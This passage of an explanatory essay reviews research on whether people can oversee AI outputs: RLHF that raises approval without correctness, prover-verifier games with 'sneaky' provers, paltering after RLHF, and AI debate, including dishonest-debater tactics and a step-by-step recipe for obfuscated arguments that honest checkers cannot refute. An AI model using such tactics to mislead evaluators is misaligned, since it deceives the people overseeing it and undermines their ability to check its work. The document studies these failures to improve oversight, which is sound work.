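Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of each story, roughly a tenth of the average passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could mainly improve how plausible the answers seemed. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers, A in some runs and B in others.

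They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. This required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which can take longer inputs, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They report no reward hacking even then, but they define it as reward going up while accuracy goes down. That definition would exclude Wen and colleagues' main finding, that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same.

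The rerun did not include human evaluators. About 28% of the corrected model's answers were still wrong, and it is unknown whether people would accept those more readily than the wrong answers it gave before training. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the programming experiment. That experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

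The original team replied that they had limited the reward models deliberately, because real judges don't have time to check long sources either, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people. A commenter on an earlier posting of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, answered that the paper had presented its setup as natural and that later papers cite it that way. On the reading task, the critics have the stronger argument. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the model seldom had what it needed to answer correctly. The result is good evidence about training on questions that neither the model nor its reward can settle, but we can't infer much from it about how often ordinary RLHF makes people worse at checking.

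### Training for correctness alone

Outputs can become harder to check even when a model isn't trained for anyone's approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

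Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on more optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

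Wen and colleagues' finding that training on true correctness did little harm is compatible with Kirchner and colleagues' result. A reward for the final answer puts no pressure on the explanation to be either clear or deceptive, so its quality can drift. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the explanations remained unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the explanations drifted until people could no longer read them.

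### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the checker. The prover earns reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new checker on solutions from both roles, including the ones that fooled its predecessor. Tricks that worked in one round tended to fail in the next, and over successive rounds the prover generally needed more training to find new ones.

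The main human study collected nearly 16,000 judgements from about 75 contractors. With each round of training, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. The checker models had only about a thousandth of the prover's training computation, so solutions that were easy for them to check might not have been easy for people. But the benefit depended on the checker's size. With a checker ten times smaller, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were again hard to read.

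Over successive rounds, the sneaky solutions went from obvious nonsense to single errors, such as a phrase translated into the wrong equation. Contractors' accuracy on them fell from round to round, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, although practice should have improved their accuracy. In the same pilot, the researchers also tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the checker, whether or not its solution was correct. People's accuracy did not improve significantly, even though the researchers retrained the checker after every round.

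A patient adult can solve grade-school problems without the model's help, so the experiment measures how clear a solution is to someone in a hurry. It can't show whether the method helps people check work they could not do themselves. The method also needs problems with known answers, because both roles' rewards depend on whether the solution is correct.

### The cost of making outputs easy to check

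Training for checkability achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suspect their estimate overstates the loss, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a solver model only to be correct and uses a second model, the translator, to rewrite each finished solution in a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions appeared more legible, with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers had not yet tested them on people. If the translator hid the solver's mistakes, wrong answers would be harder to catch, so the game is designed to encourage translations that are faithful to the original as well as checkable.

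Reasoning models trained largely on correct answers also produce text that people find hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated four kinds of reasoning text. DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning scored lowest on every measure of clarity. Summaries and after-the-fact explanations of it scored higher, and step-by-step solutions generated by a conventional algorithm scored highest. These ratings measure how clear the text seemed, and a wrong argument can also seem clear.

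### Persuasion in later models

Wen and colleagues' account assumes that gains against a stand-in for people carry over to real people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) supports this assumption with a Llama model trained to write product descriptions using feedback from a simulated audience. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), real participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy than the untrained model's. The participants judged appeal, so the result doesn't show whether they also became worse at noticing false claims.

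*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how RLHF changes a model's responses. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating. In a marketplace task, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) became more common. A checker who verifies each statement separately would not catch paltering.

The age and size of Wen and colleagues' models matter less for persuasion in general. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. But some of the models were trained specifically to persuade, so the study provides little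 evidence about whether ordinary RLHF has this effect by accident.

One possible remedy is to ask for people's judgement later, when they know more. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), shoppers rated their satisfaction immediately after deciding whether to buy something on a model's advice. They later chose whether to keep or return the item, as a measure of regret. *RLHS* proposes training models on simulated hindsight instead of first impressions. Models trained this way outperformed RLHF models on every measure in tasks outside the training domain. Delayed feedback works only if the consequences show up soon enough, as they do with a purchase, but a flaw in a proof or a security hole may stay hidden for years.

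### Evaluators who get help from an AI

An AI assistant could help evaluators check work despite short time limits and limited expertise, but they may adopt its mistakes. In Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters saw a model's verdict on a factual claim along with its evidence and reasoning. They did worse than unaided raters on claims the model had got wrong. Showing them two outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this problem.

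Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 participants. On the questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two likeliest answers with explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller ones helped with reading comprehension and factual research, but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively.

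*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including tests for deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three raters voted on each item. Some raters saw three candidate answers from a Sonnet model, in random order and with reasons. Others worked through subtasks prepared by a Gemini model, many of which were already filled in.

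| | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall human accuracy, without → with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right (percentage points) | +7.3 | +11.5 |

Raters became much worse at correcting the model, which the overall figures don't show. Without help, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. When they could see Sonnet's candidate answers, that share fell to about 7%. Raters often missed the right answer even when it was displayed. On one set of deception tests, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. The display didn't show which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they were not just following its ranking. Raters also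 recognised fewer of the unsafe plans with either kind of help than without it.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show that the help caused these changes. The raters were also crowd workers, and specialists might be better at resisting bad suggestions. But the models had not been trained against these raters, so the models' mistakes were closer to the accidental errors of an honest producer. Training for the raters' approval could make such mistakes harder to correct.

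Hearing an opposing argument seems more promising. Human judges of debates between AI systems reached 70.1% accuracy on controversial factual claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people revise mistaken judgements after a debate, which is a reason not to replace them with AI judges too quickly. When the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was given mistaken beliefs, debate lowered its accuracy by a further 5 to 9 percentage points. Debate still depends on an opponent who can find the mistake in an argument. In human debates about physics problems, even people who knew that an argument was wrong could not always find the mistake.

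## The 2020 physics debates that exposed obfuscated arguments

Debate is a game in which two AI systems argue before a judge, whose verdict serves as their training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions so hard that people may miss the flaw in a wrong answer even after an AI system has explained the answer. An opponent rewarded for winning has a reason to find the flaw and show it to the judge. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI tested the idea with people as debaters. The team fixed several weaknesses in the rules, then found wrong arguments that an honest expert could not refute.

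### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues suggest training a single model to play both sides. After training, the model only has to give its opening answer, because answers that lose debates should have become rare.

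The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. A full comparison would branch into climate, prices, flights and much else, but the judge hears only one line of argument. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the outcome of that line is evidence about the branches they left out.

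Longer arguments need recursion, in which the debate moves to one part of the argument, then to a part of that part, until it reaches a claim the judge can check. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of the OpenAI team's work in late 2019, gives a toy example. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support the total, this debater claims that five of them are 10 or less, and the honest debater objects that only four are. To support the five, the dishonest debater claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10, and the honest debater objects that there is only one. The judge now has a handful of numbers to check instead of 20. Each round halves the range, so about 30 rounds would cover a range of a billion.

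The honest debater must know which half contains the false count. Irving and colleagues could assume this in their mathematical results because they gave the debaters unlimited computing power. In their one formal experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed and revealed six pixels between them to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. But the experiment didn't test whether the honest debater could find a mistake in a long argument, because both programs could see the whole image and neither had to search for one.

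### Physics puzzles for judges who don't know physics

The OpenAI team used people because the language models of the time were too weak for such debates. The debaters knew physics, and the judge was a layperson. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. If laypeople can't get honest answers from human experts this way, they will probably also struggle to get them from AI systems that know more than they do.

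Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because videos showed the answer but nobody on the team could explain it.

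In one of Epstein's puzzles, icebergs float in three baths that are full to the brim. One berg contains an air bubble, another unfrozen water and the third an iron railway spike. When they melt, the first two baths stay full and the level in the third falls. A floating berg pushes aside its own weight of water, so meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface, but the spike pushes aside less water after it sinks than it did when the ice held it up. The puzzle is harder than it looks. A reader of the book, neorich, objected in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level* that the trapped air also has weight. It helps push the berg down and then escapes, so the first bath's level should also fall slightly.

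Finding good judges took several attempts. At first, crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk read debate transcripts, but they hurried. The team then used intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but even they were not reliable. Barnes and colleagues therefore set a target for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

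Barnes wrote in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* that, by August 2020, judges had five minutes to decide a debate's final round. She was offering trained honest debaters $30 an hour and looking for opponents who were good at physics, argument and deception and believed they could win dishonestly. These opponents would supply the optimization pressure, since they would know the rules and look for ways around them.

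*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes how the team screened the judges. Applicants had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which ensured that the debate questions would still be hard for them. The team also appointed a "question-definer", who could clarify the wording of a problem without seeing the debate or the answer, so that the debaters wouldn't argue about definitions.

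### Four dishonest tactics and the rules against them

The first tactic was to avoid the weak point in an argument, which free-form debates allowed the dishonest debater to do. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, the debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

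Dividing the debates into rounds made them vulnerable to misleading implications. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, which left the honest debater with no false claim to dispute. The team therefore added a question to every argument: "Given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater could choose to argue about this question, a move the team called meta-debate.

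Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the bath overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but this doesn't make the bath overflow. An increase in the combined displacement of ice and air would, but that displacement doesn't increase. The debater could defend either step by choosing the meaning that made it true, and a judge who concentrated on one step would not notice the switch.

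The remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose a meaning to protect the step under attack. The honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow if the copy answers "the ice alone", and the claim that displacement increases if it answers "ice and air". If the answer varies, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

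People cannot be copied, so the team devised substitutes. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters could return to the original statement and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer.

The fourth tactic, looping, exploited the choice of which claim to debate next. If a random debater chooses, a dishonest one can keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reaches a claim the judge can decide. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes said that forced draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

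The team's solution was a rule called recursion payments, under which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, expose the mistake and regain the points by winning. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake.

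The rules also had to allow for uncertainty. If a claim is 98% likely and the dishonest debater calls it 99.99% certain, a judge who only picks the better answer will favour the exaggeration 98% of the time. The team therefore scored debaters on the probabilities they stated, with a heavy penalty for being confident and wrong. Debaters could also make one probability depend on another. An honest debater could say that at least one of two claims is false, without saying which, by calling the first 50% likely and the second impossible if the first is true.

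### Wrong arguments that the honest debater could not refute

Recursion payments reward an honest debater for knowing where the opponent went wrong, but late in 2019 the team met a case in which the honest debater did not know. Barnes was playing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was convinced that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. In the honest role, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The rules at that time treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

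Barnes and Christiano later concluded that a dishonest debater can often produce such arguments on purpose, and they named them obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three conditions hold:

- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no simple way of searching through it is likely to find one of them.
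- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An honest argument can also be long and depend on many steps, so the dishonest debater can claim that it too contains flaws that are too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This may be because the opponent would not have found it, or because the honest debater doesn't know whether they would have. Or the honest debater may know that the opponent would have found it, but only from long experience with similar problems, which is difficult to convey in a debate.

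The team drew example trees for problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the subquestions below it are together supposed to establish its dishonest answer. In one tree, the wrong answer, "It speeds up", rests on two subquestions that the dishonest debater answers "yes", and each "yes" rests on further subquestions. Somewhere in the tree, either a dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest one, or the answers below a node don't support that node's dishonest answer. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the place except by looking at every node. At all the early branchings, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

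A commenter noticed the same ignorance in the honest debater's probabilities for the ball problem. The debater doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

Recursion does little to help an honest debater who has to guess which branch contains the false claim. Suppose an argument splits in two five times, and one of the 32 final claims is false. If the honest debater picks a branch at random each time, they reach the false claim about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the debate ends on a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

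To build such a tree, the dishonest debater supports the wrong answer with a claim that sounds like honest reasoning but has only about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends both that claim and its connection to the answer in the same way. This method also works in formal logic. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate could fail when the best reply takes too much computation to find. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create this situation deliberately.

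### Why honest arguments look much the same

Barnes and Christiano also drew trees for correct answers. These had around 30 nodes before they were even half expanded. For claims at the ends of branches, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100% confidence from the honest debater and 96% from the dishonest one. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

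The judge needs to be so confident because the honest debater has much more to lose than to gain by giving a higher probability than the opponent. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a probability of 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%, and each is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome the judge settles on. If the judge decides the claim is true, the honest debater gains only 0.04 points on the opponent. If the judge decides it is false, the honest debater falls behind by 3.7 points. The judge therefore has to be about 98.9% sure of the claim before the honest debater has the better expected score.

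Even a gap of four percentage points adds up over a long argument. If 30 claims are independent and each is 96% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 29%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The dishonest debater can therefore concede that nearly every step is right and still claim that the argument as a whole probably fails.

The honest tree for the iceberg puzzle had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached an end. At one node the honest debater would probably have lost, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air. neorich's worry about the weight of the trapped air leads to the same complication. The book's short explanation satisfies someone who already understands floating bodies, but defending it against every possible challenge takes a much longer argument.

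The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases, a complicated argument that one debater says is unlikely to contain a flaw and the other says probably does, without being able to say where. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct, as is every step the judge checks in the honest one. To distinguish them reliably, the judge has to check a large part of the argument. Anyone who can do that doesn't need a debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and have a checker go through them.

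A commenter made the related suggestion that both debaters write out their arguments beforehand, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. A judge could instead reject every long argument in which someone alleges a flaw that nobody can find. That judge would never accept an obfuscated argument, but would also reject honest ones, including the long arguments that debate was supposed to make checkable.

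Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of an obfuscated argument. Such an argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but an honest argument may too. An expert who reached the right answer by instinct or with a shortcut has to construct explicit steps for a judge who doesn't share that experience. Length and complexity don't distinguish the two either, since honest argument trees can also be long and complex.

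### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

Another commenter proposed that if an expert can tell that an argument has this misleading structure, the honest debater should shift the debate to whether it does. This extends the meta-debate rule from what the claims imply to how the debater built the argument.

Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could always justify the suspicion. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. That feeling can be reliable, but the judge can't check it without going through the many cases the expert learned it from, most of which the expert probably doesn't remember. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove step by step to a layperson with the same confidence. Debate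 is meant to check explicit reasoning and is poorly suited to knowledge that comes from patterns in experience.

A judge's ability to spot a suspicious argument also depends on how well they know the field. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges would have the same problem in any field they need an AI system to explain.

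The proposal is more convincing when the honest debater can explain the difference. In a dispute over whether a huge number has any prime factors, for example, the honest debater can point out that an error in a short proof should be much easier to find than the factors themselves, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake is evidence for the proof. Barnes and Christiano accept that debate could probably handle this case, but they found no comparable explanation for their physics examples.

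### How strong the evidence is

The physics evidence consists of a few worked examples. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce obfuscated arguments at will. The team had devised a number of them and judged from these that someone with practice could become good at producing them. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. *Debate update* reports no figure for how often judges accepted an obfuscated argument. The examples therefore can't show how common the problem is, and a physicist new to the arguments might, given a few hours, find flaws that the debaters missed.

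Experiments with human debaters could also understate the danger. People have little practice building obfuscated arguments, whereas a model trained on a judge's verdicts could get a lot. Its honest opponent would also be training and might get better at finding flaws. The physics debates don't show which side would improve faster, but they do show that the 2020 rules don't guarantee the honest debater an advantage when neither side can find the mistake.

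Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only if a random search through it would expose any problem. The argument would have to be small enough for such a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. Barnes told Filan that the problem made debate significantly less powerful than she had hoped, though she didn't think the team had established it firmly enough to convince others.

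One commenter wondered whether the problem is peculiar to physics. Reading comprehension experiments, which the FAR.AI talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes as a common stand-in for harder tasks, are not well suited to answering that question because a debater who has the text can often expose a lie with one quotation. Barnes and colleagues tried such a task in 2019, with judges who saw only limited quotations, before settling on physics. They preferred physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, as they would be if an AI system knew far more than the person supervising it.

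## How an argument can contain a flaw that neither side can find

A physicist new to the 2020 debates might have found flaws that the debaters missed. There are clearer examples in number theory and logic, where both debaters can be certain that an argument contains a false step but have no better way to find it than guessing.

### Denying every factor of a large number

The simplest example from Barnes and Christiano concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. The debate is about whether it is prime. A computer can settle this quickly with a primality test, which can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. One such test uses Fermat's theorem that dividing 2^(*n*−1) by any odd prime *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 must be composite,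 and we can conclude this without knowing that its factors are 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test, which is related but more reliable, works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

The honest debater reports the test's result and proves that the test is never wrong when it labels a number composite. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that both claims seem equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but not which. Whichever claim they debate next, the dishonest debater can split its range again and claim that neither part contains a prime factor.

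A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the denials need to cover only that range. For RSA-2048, exactly one prime in the range is a factor. Someone who could always tell which half contains it would find it after about 1,024 halvings and so factor RSA-2048, which no known practical method can do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) points out that the dishonest debater turns an easy question into many hard ones with almost no effort, while the honest debater has to solve a hard one to win.

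Barnes and Christiano thought debate could probably handle this example, because the honest debater can explain to the judge how the two arguments differ. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. The judge could do that for a primality test, but nobody could check every candidate factor. A judge could also learn to distrust arguments that rule out factors one range at a time when a direct test exists.

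Factoring is also unusual because a debater can do a great deal of work on it and have almost nothing to show, as a commenter noted under Jonah Brown-Cohen's 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. Someone who has tried a trillion possible factors of RSA-2048 is in practically the same position as someone who hasn't started. Milder forms of the problem are common. A debater asked for the best design for something may offer the best one found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with more time can usually produce the better design, so the judge can see whether the answer changes when one side gets more resources. The commenter hoped to prove that cases as extreme as factoring occur only in problems with some extra structure that a debate could exploit.

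### One false leaf among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that doesn't depend on factoring. It uses statements of the form *P* ⇒ *Q* ("*P* implies *Q*"), which are false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false.

Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a proposition *A* that both sides consider 50% likely, then asserts *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*, which together prove *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of these assertions must be false. It is *A* ⇒ *F* if *A* is true, and *A* otherwise. Neither debater can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true.

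If the opponent challenges *A*, the debater picks another proposition *B* that is 50% likely and asserts *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. If the opponent challenges *A* ⇒ *F* instead, the debater does the same with a new proposition *C*. The argument now has four end points, or leaves, and exactly one of them is false:

| If | the only false leaf is |
|---|---|
| *A* is false and *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
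| *A* is false and *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is true and *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

Each row has a probability of 25%. The debater can split any leaf *P* in the same way, with a new proposition *Q*, into *Q* ⇒ *P* and (*Q* ⇒ *P*) ⇒ *P*. If *P* is true, both parts are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. If *P* is false, only *Q* ⇒ *P* is false when *Q* is true, and only (*Q* ⇒ *P*) ⇒ *P* is false when *Q* is false. A split therefore doesn't change the number of false leaves. However deep the tree becomes, exactly one leaf is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

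At depth 10 the tree has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. Checking 100 different leaves at random finds the false one about 10% of the time, and being 95% sure of finding it requires checking 973. Each further level doubles the work, so at depth 20 the same confidence requires checking nearly a million leaves. The dishonest debater's work grows much more slowly because the debate follows a single path through the tree. The debater needs only one new proposition per round, or ten in a debate of depth 10.

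Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the opponent of an obfuscated argument as unable to do better than random guessing. Even an honest debater who can do better than guessing will often miss the flaw, because they have to choose the right branch every time. A debater who chooses correctly 60% of the time reaches the false leaf of a depth-10 tree in 0.6% of debates. At 90% accuracy per choice they reach it in 35% of debates, and they need about 93% to reach it in half.

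Better debate rules can't remove the need for so many human verdicts if the argument stays this fragile. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study debates in which the participants can ask for a human verdict on any question but know nothing about how people reach their verdicts. If the best way to break down a claim is to split it in two repeatedly, and both halves must be true each time, then under any rules the number of verdicts needed to find a flaw grows at least in proportion to the number of leaves.

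### The recipe in ordinary language

The logical version would not fool many judges. If *A* is the proposition that some distant digit of pi is even, then *A* ⇒ *F* might read "if that digit is even, the bath overflows". In formal logic this is true whenever the digit is odd, but a layperson would dismiss it as absurd. A debater using ordinary language therefore needs subclaims that are relevant to the question and sound honest, like those in the physics debates. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, each subclaim should also be likely to be true if the answer is right, and should have enough content to support the answer if assumed, even if the subclaim is false.

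Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a certain drug shortens colds. The debater could offer the subclaim that patients who took the drug coughed less by the third day. This subclaim may be false, or it may be true but the drug only suppresses coughing, so the flaw is in the step from less coughing to a shorter cold. The debater doesn't have to know which is the case. If the opponent asks about the coughing, the debater picks another subclaim, perhaps about how the nurses recorded the coughing.

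At each step, the debater only needs to judge which claims are plausible and uncertain. After many steps, the debater is either defending something true, which is easy, or can assume many substantial false claims that nobody has refuted, which make a false conclusion easy to support. An honest debater who follows the same steps for a true answer produces the same kind of argument.

Barnes and colleagues described a numerical version in their earlier account. Two debaters can count certain objects exactly in small ranges but can only estimate the count in large ones. They know the true total for one very large range, and the dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. To defend this claim, the dishonest debater estimates the count in each half and adds half of the remaining discrepancy to each estimate, so both are about 4 too high. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to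 reveal these errors. If it takes ten halvings to reach ranges small enough to count, the excess of 8 is spread over 1,024 ranges, and roughly 8 of them contain an error. A debater who picks halves at random reaches one of those 8 less than 1% of the time.

Ordinary language also gives the honest debater some help that formal logic does not. In the logical construction, *A* ⇒ *F* is true whenever *A* is false, which keeps the number of false leaves at one. In ordinary language, the step from less coughing to a shorter cold may be wrong whether or not the patients coughed less. If they didn't, both halves of the argument are flawed. If this happens often, false leaves multiply and a random search finds one quickly. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected for a similar reason that obfuscation works only in particular circumstances. The dishonest debater has to spread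 a small chance of error over many leaves, which is easy with ranges of possible factors. It may be much harder in a dispute over a translation, for example, where a lie could soon lead to a contradiction. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied, but nobody has shown how widely the method applies.

### The arithmetic of long honest arguments

A judge who trusts only arguments whose every step is very likely to be true can still be wrong, because small doubts add up, as they did in the physics debates. If an argument has 100 steps and each is independently 99% likely, the probability that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the whole argument to be 95% likely, each step would have to be about 99.95% likely, and few judges can tell that from 99%, especially in a field they don't know.

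The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they tend to occur together, for example because most would come from one misunderstood concept, the whole argument is more likely to be sound. In the extreme case where the steps are either all true or all false, the argument is 99% likely to be sound. An expert may know that errors in an argument's steps would occur together, but the judge has only the expert's word for it.

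Spot checks don't help much. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,024-leaf argument is equally likely to be entirely correct or to have exactly one false leaf. The judge checks 100 leaves at random and finds nothing wrong. An argument with one false leaf would pass this check about 90% of the time, so the judge should now be only about 53% confident that the argument is correct.

A single mistake can overturn an argument even when the claim doesn't require every piece of evidence to be correct. Li and colleagues imagine a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If a debater says that exactly 50 do, one mistake among those 50 overturns the conclusion, and the opponent has to check them all.

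### What debaters with unlimited computing power could settle

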